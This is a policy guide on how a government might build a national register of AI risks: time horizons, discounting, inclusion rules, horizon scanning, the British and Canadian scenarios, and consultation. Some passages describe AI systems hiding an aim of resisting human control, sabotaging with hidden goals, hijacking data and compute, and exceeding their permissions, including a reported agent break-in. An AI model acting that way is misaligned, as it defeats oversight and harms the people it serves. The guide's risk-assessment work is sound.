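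Now suppose the danger begins only in year 11, when the country comes to depend on more capable systems. Assessors who look five years ahead count no deaths. Those who look 30 years ahead count 20 dangerous years with 1,000 expected deaths in each, or 20,000 in total. At a discount rate of 3%, a death in year 11 counts as 0.72 of a death today and a death in year 30 as 0.41, so the total falls to about 11,070.

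The table compares this catastrophe with an invented heat risk that kills 500 people a year on average, starting now.

| Expected deaths | 5 years, undiscounted | 30 years, undiscounted | 30 years at 3% | 30 years at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe from year 11 | 0 | 20,000 | 11,070 | 5,390 |
| Heat, from now | 2,500 | 15,000 | 9,800 | 6,200 |

Heat ranks first over five years. AI ranks first over 30 years, but heat does if a discount rate of 7% is applied. *Benefit–Cost Analysis for Earthquake-Resilient Building Design and Retrofit*, a review of earthquake policy, gives 2–10% as typical, so 7% is not unusual. If assessors chose a milder AI accident, with a 1% yearly chance of 5,000 deaths, the expected toll would be 50 deaths a year once the danger began, and heat would rank first in every column.

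Governments have good reason to discount future money, since money invested today usually grows, but that reason doesn't apply to lives. The earthquake review notes that discounting favours people alive today over people not yet born. It mentions several alternatives for policies with long-term effects on health, such as using a discount rate that changes over time or not converting the benefits into money.

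Another argument for discounting is that society may not survive to enjoy future benefits. *Accounting for Timing when Assessing Health-Related Policies* concludes that the chance of this is small enough to leave out of the discount rate. A report on AI catastrophes has a further reason to leave it out, since including it would mean giving a catastrophe less weight because one might happen. It seems best to publish undiscounted deaths for each period and show discounted figures as a variant.

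### Why one time horizon is not enough

Five years is the most common horizon in public health risk registers, according to *A rapid review of best practices in the development of risk registers*, though some of the works it covers use or suggest 10 to 25 years to capture slower changes. People disagree so widely about AI timelines that no single period suits everyone.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before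 2028.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, meaning Erdil thinks it about as likely to come after that date as before. The gap between 2027 and 2040 overstates the disagreement, because the dates refer to different events. Patel also compared the two sides' estimates of how likely it is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil says around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says more than 50%. They differ mainly on how far AI can speed up AI research with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident that it can do so for long.

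If the AI Futures Project is right, the most important events may begin within five years, and a report that concentrates on the 2040s will come too late to help. If full automation arrives in 2040, a report with a five- or ten-year horizon won't cover it. A single figure for total risk over 30 years covers both cases, but a minister can't tell from it whether to prepare this year. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that would allow, or if it fails when events take longer.

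Forecasts also change faster than governments can write reports. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts barely changed in the August update, but they jumped in November after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Even under the group's most aggressive model, there had been less than a 4% chance of a speed-up from AI as large as the one the group inferred from METR's figures.

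Outsiders have also shortened their forecasts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel thought this was at least most of a decade away.

If a team chooses its time horizon to match the latest forecast, that horizon may well be wrong by publication. It is safer to fix two periods, such as five and 30 years, and report every risk over both. The team should also state what it assumes about policy. The November forecast, for example, applies only if nobody substantially slows development. A government considering an international agreement on AI needs to know how the risks would change if the agreement succeeded.

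### Years or capability milestones

Assessors could set the time horizon relative to an AI capability milestone rather than a calendar date. For example, they might ask what could go wrong in the two years after AI can do the work of the best AI researchers. The answer would stay useful if the expected date changed, and reaching the milestone could also trigger a new edition of the report.

Estimating risk by milestone separates disagreements about when a milestone will be reached from disagreements about how dangerous reaching it would be. A single probability combines the two. Suppose assessors agree that reaching a certain milestone would soon bring a 2% chance of a catastrophe. An official who thinks there is a 50% chance of reaching it within five years would put the five-year risk at about 1%, and one who thinks the chance is 10% would put it at 0.2%. They disagree only about timing,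 so a new forecast of when the milestone will be reached would not change the 2% estimate.

People may not agree on when AI has reached a milestone. The test for a superhuman AI researcher depends on what a company would prefer in a hypothetical choice, which outsiders cannot observe. Measured scores, which seem more objective, also leave room for disagreement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite length would be enough. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, because real work is messier.

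Calendar years are still necessary because budgets and elections follow them, and because some risks, such as a slow loss of human skill, have no obvious milestone. A team can report its main estimates over five and 30 years and add a few milestones for the risks that depend on particular capabilities. For each milestone, the mandate should name the body that decides whether AI has reached it, and should define the milestone by the real work AI must be able to do as well as by a test score.

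### Do catastrophic risks crowd out present harms?

Any catastrophe that might kill millions can dominate a ranking by expected deaths, even if the evidence for its probability is weak. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of ten million deaths is 1,000 expected deaths a year. Biased decisions, fraud and abusive images hurt people now, but they may cause few deaths, so they would rarely rank high. Ministers have limited time, and critics reasonably fear that a report on long-term AI risks would direct money and attention away from these victims.

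Registers have so far tended to err the other way, omitting most of the largest risks, as Boyd and Wilson found. Sam Hilton, a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, interviewed twelve civil servants and studied Britain's preparations for Covid-19. Hilton told Parliament in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the British assessment did not sufficiently explore risks that are very uncertain, or improbable but severe. This answers the objection for general registers, but it is less reassuring for a report devoted to AI, whose authors may well already worry about catastrophe.

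A second reply is that catastrophic risks are worth the attention. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* estimates that money spent on lowering the chance of extinction achieves at least 100 times as much as the same money spent on ordinary biosecurity measures. The calculation counts 10 million billion years of future human life, most of it belonging to people not yet born. Counting only the 8 billion or so people alive today, with 50 years left each, makes the benefit 25,000 times smaller. The paper's most favourable model then gives a cost of up to $125,000 for each year of life saved, still below its estimate of $250,000 to $2.5 million for a biological disaster that kills tens of thousands. Its least favourable model gives up to $40 million, far above that range.

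Boyd and Wilson think governments can reach the same conclusion without counting future generations. They estimate that several existential risks have higher expected deaths than any risk commonly included in registers, even when counting only people now alive and a single year. They acknowledge that the probabilities are highly uncertain, but so are those of many risks already in the registers.

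Their better argument is that governments can only debate whether a risk deserves money if it appears in the assessment, and that listing it commits nobody to spending. This argument holds only if adding one risk does not displace another, so the mandate should put harms that are already happening in a separate group. Ministers can then weigh the two groups openly, without a large but doubtful estimate in one overshadowing the other. Under the European Commission's template, governments similarly identify improbable but severe risks separately among their key risks. European Commission staff reported in 2025 that the summaries governments must submit every three years cover measures for such risks.

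### A model inclusion rule

An inclusion rule has to let in risks that have never happened without letting in everything that someone can imagine. Under the following version, a candidate enters the report if it meets all four conditions:

1. AI would cause the harm, or make it clearly more likely, more severe or harder to reverse.
2. The harm to the country, in one event or added up over ten years, could reach 200 deaths or £1 billion, or could lastingly weaken people's rights or their control over government and essential services.
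3. Someone can set out step by step how the harm would come about, and can say which steps rest on evidence and which on judgement.
4. The harm is already happening, or at least a quarter of the experts consulted put its chance within 30 years at 1% or more. This condition does not apply to harms that could exceed 0.6% of national income or 100,000 deaths.

The numbers are illustrative, and each government would need to set its own. The income threshold comes from European Commission advice. According to Kohler, the Commission recommends including risks above the threshold however rare they are, ideally with a horizon of 25 to 35 years. For an economy of £3 trillion, roughly the size of Britain's, the threshold would be £18 billion. The fourth condition uses a quarter of the experts rather than their average, so that a split panel does not exclude a risk that many of its members take seriously.

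The invented catastrophe in the worked example and large-scale fraud that uses AI would both pass. AI-written junk mail would probably fail the second condition. A warning that some future system will turn hostile, with no account of how it could do damage, would fail the third. If too many candidates pass, the team can narrow the scope of the first edition later. It should publish the candidates it rejects, with a reason and a date for reviewing each one.

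An older version of the British rule, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, did some of this well. Officials kept a list of "risks under review" that had not qualified for inclusion, along with standard reasons for exclusion. The likelihood threshold was also low. A risk generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year, and the invented AI catastrophe would be a hundred times as likely as that.

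Other parts of it are better avoided. One standard reason for excluding a risk was that there was too little evidence to assess it, which would shut out the least understood risks just when a government most needs to study them. For attacks, officials could instead rely on evidence that someone had the intent and the capability, but an AI agent that does damage by accident may not have intended any harm. Officials also tried to avoid scenarios with similar consequences. That could exclude a power cut caused by a runaway agent because it looks much like one caused by criminals, even though stopping the agent may require access to a data centre abroad.

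The group that considered new risks also discussed what adding a risk would mean for contingency planning. This gives a department that wants to avoid the extra work a reason to argue that the risk does not exist. Only departments and agencies could propose risks, although much of the knowledge about AI lies outside government. The document also misstated its own threshold, giving 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million. An assessor who relied on the percentage would have admitted risks up to a hundred times less likely than intended.

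## Horizon scanning: building the list of candidate risks

Horizon scanning widens the search for candidate risks before the team finalises the list. An inclusion rule can only filter risks that somebody has proposed, so a team that starts from what its members already worry about may assess those risks carefully but never find out what it overlooked.

One well-documented procedure comes from conservation science, where William Sutherland, a Cambridge zoologist, and colleagues developed it to find issues that could matter greatly for wildlife but that few specialists had noticed. Researchers have used it for annual global scans since 2010, according to *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*. British officials also have a manual from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), which describes 12 tools for thinking about the future.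 A team can usefully combine the two, because the conservation scans are more exact about scoring and the toolkit is more exact about collecting material.

### Collecting signals

The work starts with a scoping question. GO-Science uses an example from transport to show how much the wording matters. Officials who ask only about the future of the car are likely to miss changes in how people get around without one. Asking only what could go wrong with chatbots would be too narrow in the same way. "How could AI do serious or lasting harm to this country in the next 30 years?" is wider, but it still excludes minor failures such as a crashed payroll system.

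Scanners then look for signals, small pieces of evidence that something may be changing. For *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators identifies world-leading legislation*, 18 experts each gathered up to five issues from colleagues, social media, podcasts, official reports and recent research. An AI team should add incident reports and the results of model tests. The team also needs sources in Chinese, because China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Using earlier scans saves time, but GO-Science warns that a scan of other people's scans is inevitably out of date.

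The toolkit suggests starting with no more than ten scanners. Each writes about a page a week on one development, how it relates to the question and why it might matter, so ten scanners produce about 60 pages in six weeks. Scanners should include doubtful items. They also sort the pages into political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental categories, so that they notice when one is starting to dominate. In a scan on AI, technology will almost certainly dominate, and scanners could easily miss a change in the law on who is responsible for an automated decision.

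Interviews can gather views from people who would never contribute in writing. GO-Science recommends an hour-long conversation with seven questions, beginning with what the interviewee would ask someone from the future. In its experience, the first 12 to 15 interviews inside an organisation uncover most of the strategic issues. A team could therefore stop when several interviews in a row add nothing new. However, colleagues tend to share blind spots, so the team should apply that test separately to interviews with outsiders.

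A small panel can search widely if its members consult others. The 20 core participants in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* consulted at least 369 people, about 150 of them through the expert commissions of an international conservation body, and produced a list of 81 issues.

Software can search far more text than any panel can read, but people still have to choose the keywords and filter the results. According to the South African scan, experts also know of work that is not yet online, and can recognise an issue before it has keywords. This matters for AI, where several groups may describe the same problem in different words before anyone names it.

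### From signals to candidates

Sixty pages of signals will contain many duplicates. *Emerging threats and opportunities to managed bee species in European agricultural systems* grouped submissions by topic and by whether they were threats or opportunities, which left 63 issues to score. Topics are too broad for grouping AI risks, because one topic can include risks that need different government responses. "AI and elections", for example, could cover forged videos of a candidate, a chatbot that nudges millions of voters, and an attack on the electoral roll.

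A list of candidate risks works better if each entry states a cause, a pathway and a harm, and if two entries are merged only when all three match. Cloned voices on the telephone and AI-written emails from a fake bank can be merged because, in both cases, criminals can impersonate others cheaply (cause), and victims trust the impersonation (pathway) and lose their savings (harm). An AI system that gives bad financial advice may cost people just as much, but it needs its own entry because nobody set out to deceive them.

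Candidates should also be about equally broad. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* explains that a very broad issue, such as the regulation of the whole field, typically scores higher than any of the narrower issues it contains. "Loss of control" would score higher than "trading agents drain a pension fund overnight" for the same reason. If different parts of a candidate need quite different measures, the team should probably split it.

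### Scoring, discussing and scoring again

In the 2014 conservation scan, every core participant received a description of about 200 words for each issue and scored the issue from 1 to 1,000. An issue scored high only if it was both poorly known and likely to have substantial effects. The organisers then converted each person's scores to ranks and averaged the ranks for each issue.

Ranking each person's scores stops one enthusiast from deciding the result. Suppose three people give issue X 1,000, 200 and 210 points, and issue Y 700, 300 and 310. X has the higher average score (470 against 437), but two of the three people prefer Y, and Y has the better average rank. But the person who gave X 1,000 points may be the only one who understands it, so a team should review any issue whose scores vary widely before dropping it.

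As in a Delphi study, participants score in private, discuss the issues and then score again. Private scoring makes it harder for a senior member to sway the vote. The discussion lets participants point out that an issue is already well known, or that a step in its pathway cannot work.

A government using this method should score novelty and importance separately, and use novelty only to decide which candidates need more research. The conservation scale combines the two, so a well-known issue scores 1 however serious it is. That suits researchers looking for neglected topics, but it would eliminate AI-assisted cyber attacks from a national report. The importance score can be rough, since experts will judge severity more carefully later, as they did in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

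GO-Science offers two grids for sorting the results. The first uses likelihood and impact, and rates an improbable event with a high impact as a medium to low risk, although the toolkit advises scanners to report such events anyway. The second uses a development's importance and how certain its outcome is. Officials act on important developments with a certain outcome, write scenarios for important ones with an uncertain outcome, track those that are unimportant and uncertain, and set aside the rest. The second grid suits AI better because many long-term AI risks are important and uncertain, so officials would write scenarios for them.

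### Using a taxonomy as a checklist

The AI Risk Repository, a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gathers 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorts them into 24 subdomains. It is better to finish an open search before assigning each candidate to a subdomain, because a team that adopted the 24 headings as its list would find only what other people had already classified. An empty subdomain may mean that the team forgot something, or that the risk hardly affects the country. The team should find out which and record the answer.

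The number of entries under a heading is a poor guide to its importance. Subdomains average about 72 entries, but framework writers read one another, so a risk may appear often because it is easy to describe. A risk that only one framework mentions could still be the most serious.

Lists of this kind also separate risks that may do most damage together. For example, AI-written malware could put a hospital out of action for weeks if too few staff can run it without computers. Twenty-four subdomains make 276 possible pairs, too many to study in depth. A team can start with pairs in which one risk removes the defence against another, and use links between risks already identified in work such as Britain's Chronic Risks Analysis.

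Slow change is also easy to miss in a list of headings, because a heading doesn't show how quickly a risk develops. One official approving an AI recommendation without reading it would not count as an incident, but if thousands of officials do so for ten years, the country may lose the ability to decide without AI. Scenarios handle combinations of risks and gradual change better, because their writers have to explain how a whole society changes from one year to another.

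### Britain's AI scenarios

The British government quickly wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit it hosted that November. Over 50 experts contributed to its *Future risks of frontier AI* (2025), which officials drafted before the summit and later updated. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) contains the full scenarios and says that more than 70 experts contributed across both documents.

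The team first listed 27 uncertainties, such as the supply of computing power and public feeling about AI, and grouped them into five: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. For each of the five, they described two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 (2⁵) possible combinations. They then compared every pair of outcomes and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. Ruling out a single pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, so a few judgements can largely determine which ones remain. Thirteen remained, and experts voted to help choose the final five.

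GO-Science deliberately left out benign scenarios. Like the 2026 edition, the scenarios assumed no new action by the British government. Most of the experts thought such action would be needed to deal with the risks.

For the June 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science made labour displacement a separate uncertainty, because how widely people use AI is a different question from what it does to their jobs. That made six critical uncertainties. The team scored each from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations, and used research and expert judgement to build five scenarios:

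| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for access means that many companies compete and the public can use the best systems. (Slow Burn's access score is 3 in the narrative but 2 in an annex.) A high score for security means that AI does what its operators intend and serious misuse is rarer. The scores are relative to the year of writing, so a team cannot compare them across the two editions. Even a 1 for capability in the 2026 edition means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026.

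Augmented Growth is a new, more hopeful scenario in which dangerous incidents lead to better safety techniques and people stay involved in most tasks. It replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which powerful open-source agents cause accidents and help attackers. The team merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off, where the leading AI system hides its aim of resisting human control.

Before the merger, Unpredictable Advanced AI combined the highest capability score with a 2 for use. In the 2026 set, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption, but a team that takes its candidate risks from these five scenarios might miss the risks in that case, such as those from a powerful system that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

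The scenarios are still a good source of candidates. Someone scanning for risks can list every harm in each one and note how many scenarios it appears in. Young people's dependence on AI companions appears in both Slow Burn and Take-Off, so it doesn't require rapid progress. Sabotage by a system with hidden goals appears mainly in Take-Off. Each scenario also has a short outlook to 2040, which is much less detailed but useful for a report with a 30-year horizon.

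### The Canadian scenarios

A Canadian exercise started from national security and reached more extreme futures. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister, brought together about 30 officials, researchers and people from industry for a day. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe futures built from three variables: five possible rates of progress in AI, whether people can reliably control it, and whether many developers, two or only one lead the field. These make 30 combinations, from which they chose five:

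- **AI Stall:** progress almost stops, but people adopt existing systems widely.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI advances quickly without matching people at everything, and might accelerate at any moment.
- **Hypercompetition:** two or more rivals each control a superintelligence.
- **Hyperpower:** a single actor controls the only one.
- **Rogue ASI:** nobody can control the superintelligence that somebody has built.

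The British team removed combinations that seemed implausible. Cass-Beggs and da Mota instead looked for futures that were extreme or neglected. They think people are very unlikely to be able to control a superintelligence, but they included two scenarios in which people do, because some companies and policymakers are counting on that outcome. Those scenarios added the risk of tyranny by whoever controls a system that works perfectly, which a focus on malfunction would miss.

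Choosing extreme scenarios leaves gaps. Three of the five involve superintelligence, and the variables leave out how fast people adopt AI and what happens to jobs. The British set covers ordinary life much better. A national team would do well to take candidates from both sets and record where each came from, because a candidate found only among scenarios chosen for being extreme needs more independent evidence.

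### One candidate from first signal to finished entry

The gradual displacement of people from decisions is a good test of the method, because no single event would reveal it. Suppose a horizon scanner starts with a finding reported by the Government Office for Science, from an AI Security Institute study of more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to outside tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, the institute saw a growing number of new finance interfaces that gave AI greater autonomy, including the ability to transfer assets and trade. This finding shows that people are allowing more delegation to AI, but not that they have lost influence.

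The scanner then looks for a pathway. In the British Transformation Economy scenario, people keep final approval of strategic decisions but override AI less and less. In the Take-Off scenario, they approve almost everything, including recommendations they struggle to understand. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, like the Lords briefing on loss of control, attribute such deference to pressure from competitors. They call the result gradual disempowerment, a term from earlier researchers, and note that it could happen even if every AI system did what its own user wanted. These arguments and imagined futures make the pathway plausible but do not show that it is under way.

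Colleagues may have submitted "over-reliance on AI", "rubber-stamping", "loss of professional skills" and "mass unemployment". Over-reliance and rubber-stamping describe the same pathway, so the team merges them into this candidate. Loss of skills becomes a step in that pathway, since people who no longer practise a task cannot check it well. Unemployment stays separate because people can lose their income and still govern themselves, but the entry should mention the link.

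After discussion, the entry might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Gradual displacement of people from public decisions |
| Cause | Public bodies delegate decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper, and because others do |
| Pathway | Staff check fewer recommendations, lose the skill to check them, and reorganise their work so that it depends on the system |
| Harm | Ministers, courts and citizens can no longer correct or reverse important decisions |
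| Evidence | AI systems in finance have gained more autonomy |
| Judgement | Competition will push public bodies beyond the point where they can easily return |
| Links | Cyber attacks and outages do more damage when no staff can take over; unemployment weakens people's bargaining power |
| Signs to watch | Share of deliberate errors that staff catch; how long a body can work without its AI |
| What would weaken the case | Public bodies regularly return to manual working without difficulty |
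| Other names | Over-reliance, rubber-stamping, gradual disempowerment, passive loss of control |

The team has to choose the signs with care. If officials override AI less often, they may have stopped checking, or the system may have improved. The team can distinguish the two by planting errors and counting how many the officials catch. If they catch 45 of 50 one year and only 20 of 50 two years later, their checking has got worse, however accurate the system is.

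Some reviewers will object that delegation is not a harm, because ministers have always relied on experts and can dismiss them. The disagreement depends on whether a government could take its decisions back without unacceptable harm, so the entry treats that as a judgement and describes what would weaken it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also warn of the opposite risk, that a country which adopts AI too slowly may fall behind its rivals, and that no country can easily keep to a safe level of adoption alone.

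The candidate meets the model inclusion rule's conditions on cause, scale and pathway, since it could lastingly weaken people's control over government. The expert panel decides whether it is likely enough to include in the report.

### How scans fail

Some exercises are horizon scans only in name. *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of research on invasive species, found that many studies used the term for near-term monitoring of particular species, and adds that a survey of hot topics is not in itself a scan. Surveys and scans easily overlap, however. For *Horizon scan 2024*, POST, the British Parliament's science office, asked hundreds of experts what issues Parliament might face within five years. It identified more than 100, including prison reform and trust in public institutions. Knowing about these issues is useful to a legislator, but few people would call them weak signals.

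A risk's name can also bias how a panel judges it. The panel may accept a familiar risk such as disinformation without asking who would do what to whom, and may be too sceptical of a risk with a new name, even when its mechanism is well understood. The team can reduce both effects by removing the names before the first round of scoring, so that people judge only the cause, pathway and harm.

Vivid stories also mislead, because each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as told. If a catastrophe needs five steps, and each has a 70% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all five happening is about 17%. Other sequences might lead to the same harm, so the team should score the harm across all plausible pathways and treat the story as one example. The 2023 vote on the British scenarios was meant to select a set that was "diverse and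 interesting", which is sensible for a workshop but would be a poor test for a list of risks.

Losing track of dropped candidates is the easiest failure to prevent. In the 2014 conservation scan, the organisers found they had left out four issues by mistake and added them to the 35 with the best average ranks. They could do this only because they still knew what people had submitted. The team should log mergers as well as rejections, since a candidate can disappear into a broader one without anybody deciding against it. The log should record the reason and review date that the inclusion rule requires, who made each decision, and what new evidence would reopen it.

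### Do scans find real risks early?

There is little evidence on how often horizon scans correctly anticipate risks, and for AI it consists mainly of single cases. In one encouraging case, the UK government published a scenario in 2023, when experimental AI agents such as AutoGPT frequently got stuck in loops, in which agents of the late 2020s hijack data and computing resources to pursue their goals. The OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 showed that the scenario had the mechanism roughly right, although in the scenario the trouble came from open-source developers.

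The same paper was less accurate about who would build advanced AI. It named only American-owned developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as likely in the near future, and Amazon and Apple as possible entrants. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs, and the Government Office for Science now says America's uncontested lead has ended.

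Neither case gives a success rate. Five scenarios contain dozens of developments, some of which will come true by luck, and the scenarios were not offered as predictions. A fair test would start from a dated list that includes the rejected candidates. Some years later, people who had not written the list would grade every item and compare the results with a simple alternative, such as the AI risks that newspapers covered most when the list was written. The annual conservation scans offer more material for such a test than any AI exercise because they go back to 2010.

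Even then, grading would be difficult. An issue may become prominent partly because a scan drew attention to it, and a risk that a government averts will look like a false alarm. Graders would need to know whether anyone acted on each entry, so the team should record that too.

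## Consulting academia, industry, civil society and the public

After horizon scanning, the team should send its list of candidate risks to people outside government, who hold much of the evidence and would suffer most of the harm. It should ask them for facts and criticism that might change an entry, and for their opinions on which risks are worth bearing. The team needs to keep these two kinds of response separate, because the number of people worried about an event doesn't affect how likely it is, and expertise in AI gives nobody a special right to decide how much danger other people should live with.

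### What each group knows and wants

AI companies hold test results, usage data and incident reports that outsiders rarely see, but they also have money at stake. A company may play down a danger to avoid regulation, or emphasise a danger whose remedy, such as a costly licence, would hurt smaller rivals more. Officials should therefore ask for records rather than opinions. For example, they could ask how often a company's agents exceeded their permissions last year and how the company found out, since a general question such as "Are your agents safe?" is easier to answer with vague assurances.

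Academics can check whether a company has interpreted its records correctly. For example, a statistician might notice that an incident rate covers only the failures that customers reported. But researchers tend to think their own subject is important, and some depend on companies for money or access to models, so the team should ask them to declare their interests.

Charities, trade unions and consumer groups often meet people harmed by AI before any statistics on the harm exist. A welfare adviser may know several people who lost benefits through an automated decision and could not find an official able to reverse it. The adviser can't say how common this is, since people without problems don't seek advice. Campaign groups also need to keep their supporters' attention, which gives them a reason to emphasise alarming cases.

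Members of the public can say which risks they would tolerate, and for what benefits. Few have a commercial interest in the answer, but many have never considered the question, and opinions change. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 64% of Australians thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, up from 52% in 2024. If a team consults the public and then spends two years drafting, its report may no longer reflect what people think.

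For the entry on the gradual displacement of people from public decisions, the team could put these questions to each group:

| Group | On the list of candidates | On the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | How often do public bodies override your system's recommendations? | Which statements about your systems are wrong? |
| Academics | Has anyone measured whether staff who rely on AI lose the skill to check it? | Does the evidence support each step of the pathway? |
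| Civil society | Who has suffered from a decision that nobody could correct? | Whose experience have we left out? |
| Public | Which decisions should a person always make? | How much slower could a service be, if that kept people in charge of it? |

Companies need to see what the draft says about their own systems, because some of it will be wrong. They should not see the provisional ranking before anyone else does, since that would give them a head start in lobbying against it. Governments should ask the public about slower services late in the process, because people can't weigh a risk until somebody has described how bad it might be.

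### Choosing how to ask

No single instrument reaches all four groups. The costs and times in this table are rough planning estimates.

| Instrument | Best use | Cost | Time | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call for evidence | Finding facts and objections the team did not expect | Cheap to open, but staff time grows with every reply | 4–12 weeks, plus analysis | Organisations with policy staff reply most |
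| Invited roundtable | Working through a specific disagreement | Some staff time, travel and fees | One day, after a month's preparation | Organisers invite people they know; confident speakers dominate |
| Confidential company briefing | Unpublished tests and incidents | Few fees, but much legal and security work | Weeks or months to agree terms | The company chooses what to show |
| Standing panel | Quick advice when the evidence changes | Yearly fees and a small secretariat | Months to appoint, then days per question | Members grow to think like each other, or like officials |
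| Citizens' dialogue | Learning which risks people would accept | High per participant: recruitment, payment, facilitators, experts | 3–6 months | Organisers frame the issue; busy people decline |

These consultation methods work better in sequence. An open call shows who disagrees with whom, so the team can invite those people to a roundtable and start with their disagreements. A dialogue can then address any disagreements that turn out to be about values.

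A confidential briefing needs the most care because outsiders cannot check it. The team can send every large developer the same written questions, so that a refusal to answer is easy to notice. It can also bring an academic with security clearance to the briefing to challenge the answers. The published report should mark each judgement that rests on confidential evidence.

Expert surveys can also include people from several of these groups. Participants in the Delphi study on AI risks came from industry, academia, government and the community, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). But the researchers chose all of them for their expertise in AI risk, so a panel like this can't replace public consultation.

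### New Zealand's two rounds

New Zealand has tested consultation on long-term reports more thoroughly than most countries, because for nearly six years the law required it twice per report. Under the Public Service Act 2020, the head of each government department had to produce a long-term insights briefing on trends, risks and opportunities at least every three years. Officials wrote the briefings independently of ministers. Departments had to consult the public on each briefing's subject and again on a draft, and take the feedback into account when finishing it (rule reproduced in McGuinness Institute, 2021).

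*System-wide review of the process for the first round* (2023), by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), covers the first 19 briefings, which looked between 10 and 40 years ahead. It reports that consultations drew anywhere from fewer than 30 responses to 2,800. If an official needs 15 minutes to read and classify each response, 30 take a day and 2,800 take one person almost 19 weeks. A team working on AI can't know in advance how many responses it will get, so it should arrange for extra readers before it opens the consultation.

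Consulting on a topic does not always change it. After 105 written and oral submissions on the topic of the national security briefing, DPMC confirmed the topic and published a summary of them. The Public Service Commission, which oversees government departments, received 53 written submissions on the proposed topics for its first briefing and also spoke to four experts. Its *Long Term Insights Briefing subject matter summary of submissions* explains that the responses informed both the choice of topic and the issues to investigate, and that later briefings might cover the topics not chosen. A four-week consultation for the second briefing attracted 60 submissions, according to the Commission's *Our second long-term insights briefing*.

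In the review, DPMC listed the staff and money needed for two rounds of consultation among the main difficulties that departments faced. Its guidance encouraged departments to write briefings together, partly to reduce the burden on the public. By 2026 there were 34 briefings to produce, according to New Zealand's public broadcaster (RNZ, 2026). If each had gone through both rounds separately, the public would have faced 68 consultations in three years, or one every 16 days.

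The New Zealand Parliament then cut the system back through its *Public Service Amendment Act 2026*. Since 3 June 2026, only DPMC has had to produce a briefing, and it has to consult the public only on a draft. Of the 94 submitters on the bill, 68 opposed it (New Zealand Parliament, 2025), but the bill changed much else in the public service, so they were not necessarily defending the briefings. The Clerk of the House of Representatives objected more specifically that parliamentary committees had used departments' briefings to examine long-term problems in their own fields, and that a single briefing would give them less to work with. The Clerk accepted that the briefings needed better coordination but suggested that departments should keep the duty to write them (RNZ, 2025).

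Consulting only on a draft saves money, but the public can then comment only after officials have made the largest choices. A report on AI risks has a fixed subject, so the equivalent of New Zealand's abandoned first round is a consultation on the list of candidate risks and the rule for including them. Ireland's government does something similar when it asks for comments on a draft list of strategic risks. Adding a risk is easy at that stage, and someone who would never read a 200-page draft can comment on a two-page list. A team that can afford only one full consultation could still publish the list for four weeks and ask what is missing.

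### The case against leaving it to experts

One reason to consult the public is that much of the thinking about long-term AI risk began in an academic field whose moral assumptions have been challenged as unusual. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticises this field, which studies human extinction and global catastrophe. It argues that the field's most influential approach combines three unusual moral views: that there is value in moving beyond human biology; that we should maximise total well-being, including that of people who might never exist; and that the far future deserves enormous weight.

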